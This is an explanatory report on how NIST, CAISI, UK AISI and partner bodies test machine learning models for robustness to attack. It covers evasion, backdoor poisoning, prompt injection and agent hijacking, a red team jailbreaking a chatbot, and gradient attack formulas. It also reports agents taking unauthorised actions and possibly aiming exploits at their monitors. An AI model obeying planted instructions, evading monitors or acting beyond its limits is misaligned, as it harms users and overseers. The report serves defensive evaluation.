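# Government-run testing of machine learning models for robustness to attacks: the role of standards bodies in AI evaluation

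## Attacks, robustness and the bodies that test for it

Machine learning models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and people who want a model to fail can exploit what it has learned. Robustness to attack is the extent to which a model keeps working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers have studied this problem, known as adversarial machine learning, since at least 2004, when early work showed how to fool the classifiers in spam filters. Universities and AI companies do much of the testing, and governments do some too. In the United States, much of the government testing falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency better known for its work on weights, measures and industrial standards.

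In the best-known attack on an image classifier, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) designed patterns of black and white stickers that made the classifier misread the road signs they were on. They searched for a pattern that would keep working as viewing conditions changed, and they did not alter the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on the subject, includes among the field's well-known cases a model that mistook stop signs, still recognizable to a human driver, for speed limit signs.

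An AI agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it act through tools, can be attacked in another way. Suppose an employee gives an agent access to a mailbox and asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward the latest invoices to addresses the stranger lists. If the agent complies, the invoices leave the company without anyone stealing a password. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who can write the data can try to give the model instructions. They compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

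### Threat models and NIST's catalogue of attacks

A model can be robust only to particular attackers, so a test has to start from a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. The sticker attacker wants a wrong label, knows the inner workings of the classifier, can change part of a sign's surface and has the resources to run a long computer search. The attacker who writes to the mailbox wants the invoices, may know nothing about the model, controls the text of one email and takes a few minutes to write it. A defence that stops one of these attackers may not stop the other.

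NIST circulated a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NISTIR 8269, in 2019 and published a full edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues). The March 2025 edition separates predictive models, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. It sorts attacks by when they happen in the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

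NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on predictive models. An attacker may want to stop others from using the system (availability breakdown), make it produce wrong results (integrity violation) or extract information from it (privacy compromise). For generative models it adds a fourth, misuse, where the attacker wants the model to produce something its developer has tried to block.

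| Attack class | Stage | What the attacker controls | Goals it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | The input to the model | Integrity |
| Poisoning | During training | Some of the training data, or the model itself | Availability, integrity; in generative models also privacy |
| Privacy attack | After training | Queries to the model | Privacy |
| Direct prompt injection, including jailbreaks | After training | The attacker's own prompts | All four |
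| Indirect prompt injection (agent hijacking) | After training | Web pages, documents or messages that the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy |

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The method depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A "white-box" attacker, who has full knowledge of it, can calculate whether making each pixel of an image slightly lighter or darker pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, trims the total change if it exceeds the limit set by the threat model, and repeats. A "black-box" attacker, who sees only the model's answers, can estimate the same directions by sending many slightly different inputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The black-box attacker can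 also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. This works surprisingly often because different models tend to have similar boundaries between classes. "Gray-box" attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe an investigation of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without calculating anything. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people in masks. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box attacker is a very strong assumption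 but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. That is reasonable for a security test, but a poor white-box score does not by itself show a high rate of actual fraud.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data or the model itself so that the model learns a fault. Some poisoning makes a model worse at its job overall, and some affects only a few chosen inputs. Backdoors are the hardest kind to test for, because the fault stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to the training set and label them "speed limit". The model would still read ordinary stop signs correctly and pass an ordinary test, because none of the test pictures has a yellow square. But if the attacker later put a yellow square on a real stop sign, the model could read it as a speed limit sign. Developers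 of large generative models collect much of their training data from the public internet, where strangers can plant material, and many companies build on models that someone else trained, which may already be poisoned.

Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data without changing the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. One widely used method relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on the examples it has seen, so if the error on the patient's file is unusually low, the file was probably among them. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to reconstruct the model, often to prepare for a white-box attack. A model that classifies every input correctly can still be vulnerable to both attacks, so "working as intended" has to include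 protecting the training data and the model itself.

Prompt injection is specific to generative models. In the direct form, the user is the attacker, and a prompt that gets around the developer's restrictions is called a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues mention one in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the user drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. In the indirect form, as in the mailbox case, the attacker never prompts the model and the user is a victim. When the target is an agent that can take actions, this is usually called agent hijacking.

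The catalogue leaves out conventional hacking of the computers that run a model. According to the catalogue, cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has a comparable proof for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they don't, so judgements about robustness depend heavily on testing.

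### Accuracy, noise and dangerous capability

Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. It is a very poor measure of robustness to attack, since a classifier could read 99 of 100 ordinary road signs correctly and fail on nearly all of them once an attacker has added stickers chosen to fool it. Vassilev and colleagues put plain inaccuracy outside their scope for this reason. Improving robustness can also reduce accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the better defences against evasion, generates attacks during training and teaches the model the right answers to them, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean inputs.

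Robustness to natural noise is closer, and easier to confuse with robustness to attack. Snow on a sign or a scratched camera lens also degrades an input, but nobody chose the snow with this model in mind. Someone testing for noise samples plausible disturbances and counts how often the model fails. Someone testing for attacks searches for whichever permitted disturbance does the damage, however unlikely it would be to arise by chance. A model may shrug off thousands of random disturbances and still have a weak spot that a deliberate search finds in minutes. (The formulas for both kinds of measurement come later.)

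A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm, such as finding flaws in software or giving advice on a chemical weapon. NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a draft on measuring such capabilities, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for public comment in November. "Uplift" means how much more a person achieves with a model's help than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which ExecutiveGov reported that US agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications under a recent executive order.

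An uplift study doesn't require attacking the model, and a robustness test can be run on a model with no harmful knowledge, such as the road sign classifier. CAISI lists the two as separate tasks. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, has one entry for evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security and another for assessing vulnerabilities and possible backdoors in adversaries' systems. Assessing the risk from jailbreaks requires both kinds of test, because the harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model's capabilities, and how easily an outsider can reach those capabilities depends on how well the model's safeguards withstand attack.

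### Attacks and uninstructed actions

An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 2026 TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By its count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In such cases the problem starts with the agent or with the people who set up its test.

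On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which introduces the term "SI control incident". An agent causes such an incident when it takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's limits on the task or the measures for human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies therefore count actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call "uninstructed" the critical qualifier.

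The mailbox agent that forwards invoices on a stranger's instructions has shown poor robustness to attack. If nobody had planted any instructions, and the agent had bypassed a block on outgoing mail because it treated sending the invoices as a useful extra, that could be a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA compare control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with ordinary security incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The categories can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to.

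The ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They follow an incident through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, the operator gives the agent only the access its task requires, restricts its network connections to an approved list where possible, and assumes that the agent will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Later practices cover monitoring, shutting down affected runs, checking containment before a restart, and telling the government and the people affected.

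One of the practices also concerns robustness. Operators often use software to monitor an agent, and the agencies want them to treat the agent's output as potentially containing exploits aimed at the monitor. When the monitor is itself a model, the agent is the attacker in the threat model.

The Mitiga co-founder argues that companies harmed by an agent care little whether it was following a hidden instruction, and that leaving prompt injection and backdoored models out of the definition creates a blind spot for the security staff who have to deal with the results. This is a fair criticism of the October document. NIST intends to cover attacks elsewhere, though its plan is of limited use to companies dealing with incidents now. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the plan, which would update the agency's general incident guidance with a Part A on cybersecurity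 incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The distinction between agent hijacking and uninstructed action is still useful for measurement, because the two need different tests. An evaluator tests for hijacking by attacking the agent and counting how often the attack succeeds, but must rule out any attack when testing for uninstructed action, or the cause of the behaviour will be unclear. Some cases will still be mixed, such as an agent that obeys a planted instruction and then goes well beyond it. The agencies' wording, which refers only to the "primary cause", seems to allow for them.

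### Who does the testing, and with what authority

Several kinds of organisation have a hand in this work, and their names make them easy to mix up.

NIST is the national metrology institute of the United States. Metrology is the science of measurement: it defines the quantity to measure, the method for measuring it and the uncertainty of the result. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory applies the same habits to computing and develops tests, test methods and reference data. It also publishes guidance, and the guidance on AI is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy creates no legal requirement and lacks the force of law. (Some NIST standards, notably in cryptography, do bind federal agencies, because a statute obliges those agencies to follow them.)

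Although the October practices are voluntary, the lawyers in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That pressure would come from courts, customers and insurers. NIST itself cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market.

If a carmaker's vehicles kept misreading stop signs with stickers on them, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, could order a recall, and NIST could work out how to measure the fault.

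Standards-developing organisations, not NIST, issue the international standards that companies cite in contracts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI, which committees of experts draft and national member bodies vote on. CEN and CENELEC play the same role in Europe, where EU law gives some of their standards legal effect. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a task group in NIST's AI consortium, a body of outside organisations that work with the agency, prepares early texts called "zero drafts" and hands them to the private-sector-led standards process.

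An accredited test laboratory can test a product only once a standard or some other agreed method exists. The manufacturer pays the laboratory to apply that method, and an accreditation body has checked that the laboratory is competent to do so. The laboratory should not invent its own definition of robustness partway through a job. This limits what it can test, because the best attack may be only a few weeks old and not yet covered by the method.

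Government AI institutes are the newest of these bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that examines the most advanced models, including how well their safeguards withstand attack. It neither regulates nor issues standards, and it is separate from Britain's metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory, and its standards body, the British Standards Institution. The United States put its equivalent, CAISI, inside its metrology institute, NIST. People from these different kinds of organizations work together fairly freely. Researchers from NIST, both governments' AI institutes, Northeastern University and the company Cisco wrote the 2025 taxonomy.

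CAISI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and remain within NIST (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). A week earlier, he had described the idea as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, adding "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In autumn 2026, with "super intelligence" now the official term for AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for all periods.

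## Why a national standards institute would build test tools

NIST cannot order a developer to fix a weak model, so it needs some other reason to spend public money on tools for attacking models. The case for doing so has five parts:

1. People who buy AI systems can't check what developers tell them about robustness.
2. Developers test with different attacks and different data, so buyers can't compare the claims either.
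3. A shared method would help everyone, but no single company has enough reason to pay for it.
4. A measurement institute sells no competing product and can't punish anyone, so companies will cooperate with it and the public will believe its results.
5. A written standard is only as good as the test behind it, so somebody has to build the test and try it out first.

Parts 1 to 3 would justify work by almost any public body. The case for choosing a measurement institute depends on parts 4 and 5, which are easier to dispute.

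### Claims that buyers can't check or compare

Suppose a bus company is choosing between two driver-assistance systems that read road signs, and each vendor says its classifier withstands 95% of attacks. The company can check accuracy by driving a bus past ordinary signs, but it can't check the claims about attacks, because it can't see the models' parameters and employs nobody who knows how to attack a classifier. NIST gives a similar reason for test tools in the documentation for Dioptra, its own test platform, where it says that users have to trust that a model works as designed because they can't see how it works inside.

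The bus company could hire a specialist, but if it can't judge a vendor's robustness claim, it will struggle to judge an evaluator's methods too. There is plenty of expertise outside government. In a March briefing on its AI work, NIST (2026) named the evaluation group METR, the company Scale AI and the think tank RAND among CAISI's research partners. But an outside evaluator may also lack permission to attack the model. CAISI's agreements with developers waive the terms of service so that its staff can jailbreak and probe the models, which suggests that the ordinary terms restrict such testing. A public method would probably help private evaluators more than it would compete with them.

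Even honest and competent tests may not be comparable. Suppose one vendor made faint pixel changes to 1,000 photographs, while the other stuck printed patches on 50 real signs. Their two 95% figures would measure almost unrelated things. Testing every combination isn't feasible either, because ten attacks, ten defences, ten model designs and ten datasets make 10,000 combinations. NIST cites this rapid growth in combinations as a reason for building Dioptra.

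Testers can share a method without running identical attacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how evaluators score a model's outputs from how they obtain them. The scoring should always be the same, but the prompts may have to differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. The guidance is about capability tests, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. An attack tuned to one vendor's classifier may do nothing to another's, and a test with only that attack would make the second classifier look robust even if a different attack would defeat it. So the method should fix the threat model, the scoring and the effort allowed to the attacker, and leave testers some freedom in the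 attack itself.

An official test method could entrench a poor metric. Developers will tune their models to a government metric, and buyers may stop asking about anything else. The network's guidance warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards tests that a machine can easily score. For road signs, that would favour testing pixel changes on stored photographs over testing stickers on a real sign at dusk. CAISI says that security benchmarks often overestimate robustness against attackers who adapt. Private benchmarks have the same weakness, however, and a public institute can report several metrics side by side and retire the bad ones. This only partly solves the problem, because a metric becomes hard to retire once contracts cite it.

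### Who pays for a shared method

A test method that everyone can use is what economists call a public good. The company that pays to develop it can't stop competitors from using it, and may even score worst on the test, so each company would rather someone else paid. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write for CAISI that American companies and consumers rely on the kind of measurement NIST works to improve. But this is CAISI's account of its own work, and it doesn't show that companies would spend too little without it.

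There is some evidence that companies already spend plenty on test tools. *Reality Check* (2025) describes an explosion in the number of AI evaluation tools and a highly competitive field. Evaluators can already download Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages that come with many public benchmarks installed. The British government backs Inspect and the Singaporean government backs Moonshot, so neither is good evidence of what the market would provide alone. But they do show that public bodies other than standards institutes can publish useful tools.

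The many available tools don't share the same definitions. One tool might count an attack as successful when the classifier gives any wrong label, and another only when it gives the label the attacker wanted. The same model will look weaker in the first tool, and a vendor can quote whichever result it prefers. Standards institutes routinely settle such definitions, while a company has little to gain from doing so alone.

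### Cooperation without powers

Developers give CAISI things they would hesitate to give a competitor. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also says developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI is also working on ways to test what developers won't hand over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research with OpenMined, a software non-profit, on running evaluations while the model, the data or the benchmark stays confidential.

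It is hard to show that companies cooperate *because* CAISI can't punish them, since they may also want the government's goodwill or contracts. An institute that depends on developers for access also has a reason not to embarrass them, because a company that dislikes one result can refuse the next test. CAISI's agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, which helps developers fix faults but gives the public little reason to trust the results.

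Pressure can also come from the government. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. NIST's AI consortium has a milder problem of the same kind. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency hadn't published any records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

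The best reply is that an institute needs separate arrangements to secure cooperation and credibility. Companies may give it access because it has no enforcement powers, but it earns credibility by announcing its rules before the test and publishing every participant's result afterwards. A developer that objects to its score then has to withdraw in public. NIST has tested face recognition software this way. Its agreements on frontier AI models don't go as far, so for those models the case that people will believe the institute's results is weaker than the case that companies will give it access.

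A bus company can't use a classified verdict, and an accredited laboratory can't repeat a secret test. These are reasons not to give the whole job to the security agencies, as some would, even though the agencies probably know more about real attackers than measurement scientists do. The United States has tried to combine the two kinds of expertise. CAISI chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the NSA and the Departments of Energy, War, and Homeland Security (including CISA). Experts from these agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified environments. But if the most effective attacks stay classified, a public test will leave them out and overstate how robust a model is against a well-informed attacker.

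### Building the test before the standard

Suppose a standard requires a road sign classifier to be "robust to evasion attacks". One laboratory tries 20 stickers, another runs a computer search for a week, and they reach opposite verdicts on the same product. To prevent this, the drafters have to specify which changes to the sign the attacker may make, how many attempts count, how the laboratory should score them and how much the score may vary between runs. To get these rules right, somebody has to attack real classifiers and find out which instructions different teams can follow with the same result.

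By March 2026, NIST had released outlines of two "zero drafts" for public comment, one on testing and evaluation and the other on documenting datasets and models.

All this takes time, and attacks change quickly, so a standards institute could easily spend three years perfecting a test for an attack that nobody uses any more. NIST's experience with cryptography shows that this risk is real, though its work on face recognition shows that good design can reduce it.

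### Cryptographic validation

NIST and the Canadian government set up a programme for validating cryptographic algorithms in July 1995. Suppose a vendor has written software for a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short code. The vendor goes to an accredited laboratory, which sends NIST's server a list of what the software can handle, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server generates matching test messages, the software computes the codes, and the server checks them. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, the agency never receives the software. It doesn't need to, because the standard determines the correct code for each message. Under the SHA-256 standard, for example, any correct program turns the message "abc" into a code beginning ba7816bf.

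Passing is only the first stage. A separate programme validates cryptographic modules, the complete hardware or software components that contain the algorithms, against the security requirements of a further standard, FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's evidence. According to an archived NIST page, US and Canadian federal agencies accept validated modules for protecting sensitive information. Because these large buyers insist on the certificate, vendors that want to sell to them have a strong commercial reason to seek it, and the programme does not have to rely on goodwill. No comparable group of buyers yet insists on a certificate for robustness to attack.

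The programme has been slow. NIST (2023) conceded that new technology, fixes and patches had outpaced its validation model. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the review process has historically struggled to keep up with the volume of modules and with faster software releases. One Intel module was on the public list of modules in process for at least 341 days, from June 2025 to May 2026, and spent 250 of those days waiting for a review to begin (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the full process can take 18 to 30 months and cost more than $200,000.

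Long queues also weaken the test. In *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), the testing laboratory atsec describes interim certificates, valid for two years, that NIST issued after a less rigorous review to vendors who would otherwise have waited months or possibly years. NIST is now trying to automate the work, much of which people still do by hand. There has been progress, at least from a vendor's point of view. Archer (2026) wrote in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the programme had spent the past year working to reduce its backlog. Even so, a developer that releases a new AI model every few months couldn't use a certificate that takes a year and a half, because it would have replaced the model by then.

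Even with a faster queue, cryptographic validation would differ from robustness testing of machine learning models mainly in what it checks. NIST's server checks whether a vendor's program computes SHA-256 correctly. Cryptographers separately test whether SHA-256 itself resists attack, as they keep trying to break approved algorithms in public. A robustness test has to provide that second kind of evidence, showing how well the model itself resists attack.

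Correct outputs are also harder to define. A road sign has one right label, but there are many acceptable ways to summarise a morning's email. Evaluators of a mailbox agent must decide which actions count as failures, and reasonable evaluators may disagree.

### Face recognition tests

NIST tests face recognition software without certifying it. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates under their names.

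One of these tests concerns people who apply for a visa or driving licence under a false name. The software searches a large database for a different picture of the person in a photograph, and the search fails if it doesn't return that picture. NIST (2018) tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers on 26.6 million photographs and found that 0.2% of searches failed, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. About 25 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2014. Products still differed widely, and NIST advised buyers to consider accuracy properly when choosing one.

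NIST's face recognition tests come close to giving buyers what public testing is meant to provide. Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test* says the purpose is to give independent information to government and law enforcement agencies deciding where and how to use the technology. The tests also show how to avoid depending on one metric. NIST's main ranking in 2018 counted how often an algorithm put the right person at the top of its list, but NIST also reported that other algorithms sometimes came out ahead when false matches had to be rare.

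The tests may not have caused the improvement they recorded. NIST attributed it to the industry-wide adoption of convolutional neural networks, a type of model that handles images well. NIST's full report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), did include wider use of benchmarks among its reasons to expect further gains. Benchmarks could plausibly help, since rankings show developers how far behind they are, but no one can test how much developers would have improved without the rankings.

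NIST has also shortened the wait between tests, which it used to hold in separate rounds, years apart. Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation* reported the change to a test that stays open indefinitely, in which developers submit software when it is ready, at most once every 120 days. NIST said it would also update its report on database searches continuously from autumn 2019 (NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019)). The programme still attracts new developers. The March 2026 update described in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* included the first entries from Iris ID and from FPT Telecom of Vietnam.

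A standards institute doesn't have to be slow. Face recognition testing is faster than cryptographic module validation because developers need only a measurement, whereas someone has to approve each module. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST had since extended the idea of privately held test data to AI models more generally.

However, the face tests have a serious gap as a model for robustness testing, because they mostly measure accuracy, and under good conditions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and cautions that accuracy declines elsewhere. These photographs don't represent attacks like the masks people wore to fool ID.me's face checks. Keeping the photographs secret stops developers from tuning their software to them,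 but it doesn't stop an attacker from inventing a new disguise. If NIST replaced the photographs with a secret collection of attacks, the collection would start to go out of date as soon as somebody invented a new attack.

### A separate institute

Britain gave the job to a new body, UK AISI, which is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, put its staff at about 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its annual budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press.

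The reporter watched the institute's red team, the staff who simulate attackers, ask a chatbot for help with anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts until the chatbot answered. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It passes the results to the developers, who try to fix the faults and report back. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

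UK AISI works quickly, and companies cooperate with it even though it doesn't write standards and has close ties to national security agencies. Their cooperation weakens the claim that companies will cooperate only with a measurement institute.

Its attacks show less than a buyer would want to know, though. A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but "about six hours" is only how long one skilled team took with its own tools on one occasion. If another model took ten hours to jailbreak, the reason might be better safeguards, an unfamiliar type of model, or the team working more slowly that day. To compare the two models, evaluators would need a procedure that other teams could repeat and an estimate of how much results vary between teams.

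Finding new attacks and turning them into repeatable measurements are different jobs, and a country needs both. Britain could leave the measurement work to its metrology institute or its standards body. The United States does both jobs at NIST, where the people who discover an attack can help write the test, but a single political decision can disrupt both.

### The international network

If every country's institute developed its own method, a vendor selling in ten countries could get ten scores that nobody could compare. Partly to avoid this, CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, founded a network of government bodies in November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Just before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*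 (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek consensus on some safety practices as a basis for standards.

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members' interests don't always coincide. When NIST announced the first agreed list of practices in February 2026, it said that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the group (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*).

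The network completed its first full guidance document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and is for independent evaluators who run existing tests. It advises them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, keep test questions or answers private where possible, check a sample of automated grades against human judgement, and record every change they make to a test while running it. These practices would also improve robustness tests.

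How much evaluators should disclose is harder to agree on. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive details such as what they have learned about jailbreaks. Other institutes cannot repeat a test without the attack it used, but publishing a working attack also makes it available to criminals.

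The guidance excludes red-team testing and tests of agents, so the network has not yet agreed on how to measure how well a language model or an agent withstands attack. Its members plan to focus on agents next.

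## How robustness to attack is measured

Researchers who work on image classifiers have largely settled on robust accuracy as the measure of robustness to attack. It is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under every attack the threat model allows.

To turn this into a formula, write an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and call its correct label y. The classifier f gives the image the label f(x). An attacker adds a change δ (delta), which has one number for each pixel. In the most common threat model, the attacker may change every pixel but may not move any of them by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). For n test images:

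> robust accuracy at ε = (number of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε) ÷ n

A test for natural noise uses an average where this formula has "every":

> accuracy under noise = the average, over the n images, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is random

If one random disturbance in a million makes the classifier misread a particular stop sign, that sign adds 0.999999 to the total for accuracy under noise and 0 to the total for robust accuracy.

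Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0. It can't rise as ε grows, because a larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does.

A limit on how much each pixel can change is convenient for calculation, but it poorly describes attacks on road signs. Stickers change a few pixels drastically and so exceed the limit, while a faint haze over the whole picture stays within it. Other threat models limit the combined size of the changes or confine them to a patch. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that models trained against small changes to every pixel may not withstand large changes to the background.

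### Upper and lower bounds

Nobody can check every δ. Even if the attacker could only raise each pixel by ε, lower it by ε or leave it alone, an image of 10,000 pixels would have 3^10,000 possible versions. Evaluators therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy.

An image doesn't count towards robust accuracy if an attack fools the classifier on it. When an attack fails, a better one might still have worked, so the share of images the classifier still gets right under an attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

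The lower bound comes from certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. An image counts toward the bound if the classifier labels it correctly and it has a certificate. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the method of proof may have been too crude to show it.

> share certified and correct ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives the attacks tried

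A vendor can therefore get a flattering figure, without lying about anything, by running a weak attack and calling the result "robust accuracy".

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method is one of the oldest evasion attacks on neural networks and one of the simplest. It is a white-box attack. The evaluator takes an image that the classifier gets right and does the following:

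1. Run the image through the classifier and calculate the loss J(x, y), a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓJ, which has one number per pixel and shows how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became lighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each number: plus means that lightening the pixel hurts the classifier, and minus means that darkening it does.
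4. Move every pixel by ε in its harmful direction.
5. Bring any pixel that has gone below 0 or above 1 back into range, and give the new image to the classifier.

As a formula, before that last correction:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Developers use the same kind of gradient in training, when they adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. The evaluator instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no other change within the limit could raise it further.

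The method works because its many tiny changes all push the classifier's score in the same direction. Suppose moving any one of 10,000 pixels by ε shifts the score by one unit, up or down. The attack then shifts the score by 10,000 units, while random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 100 (the square root of 10,000), because most of the shifts cancel out.

In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018) runs the attack on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The classifier got 98.73% of them right with no attack, 90.59% at ε = 0.1, 55.79% at ε = 0.2 and 16.54% at ε = 0.3. The changes to the images became noticeable at about 0.15, although people could still read the digits at 0.3. Accuracy fell unevenly, by about 2 percentage points between 0 and 0.05 but by 22 between 0.15 and 0.2, so a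 vendor who reports accuracy at a single value of ε can choose one just before the steep drop.

### Repeating the step

One large step relies on a gradient that the evaluator calculated at the original image, and the harmful direction for a pixel may change along the way. The iterated form takes many smaller steps of size α (alpha) and recalculates the gradient after each one:

> xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

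Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and "clip" moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1. To make the classifier give a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit", the evaluator uses that label in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, the single-step attack takes little computation but often fails, especially when the defender expects it. They describe a small number of steps, such as 40, as a good compromise between computation and success. Starting from a random point within the limit improves the attack considerably. Researchers usually call this version projected gradient descent, or PGD. An evaluator can run it from several starting points and count the image as a failure if any run succeeds.

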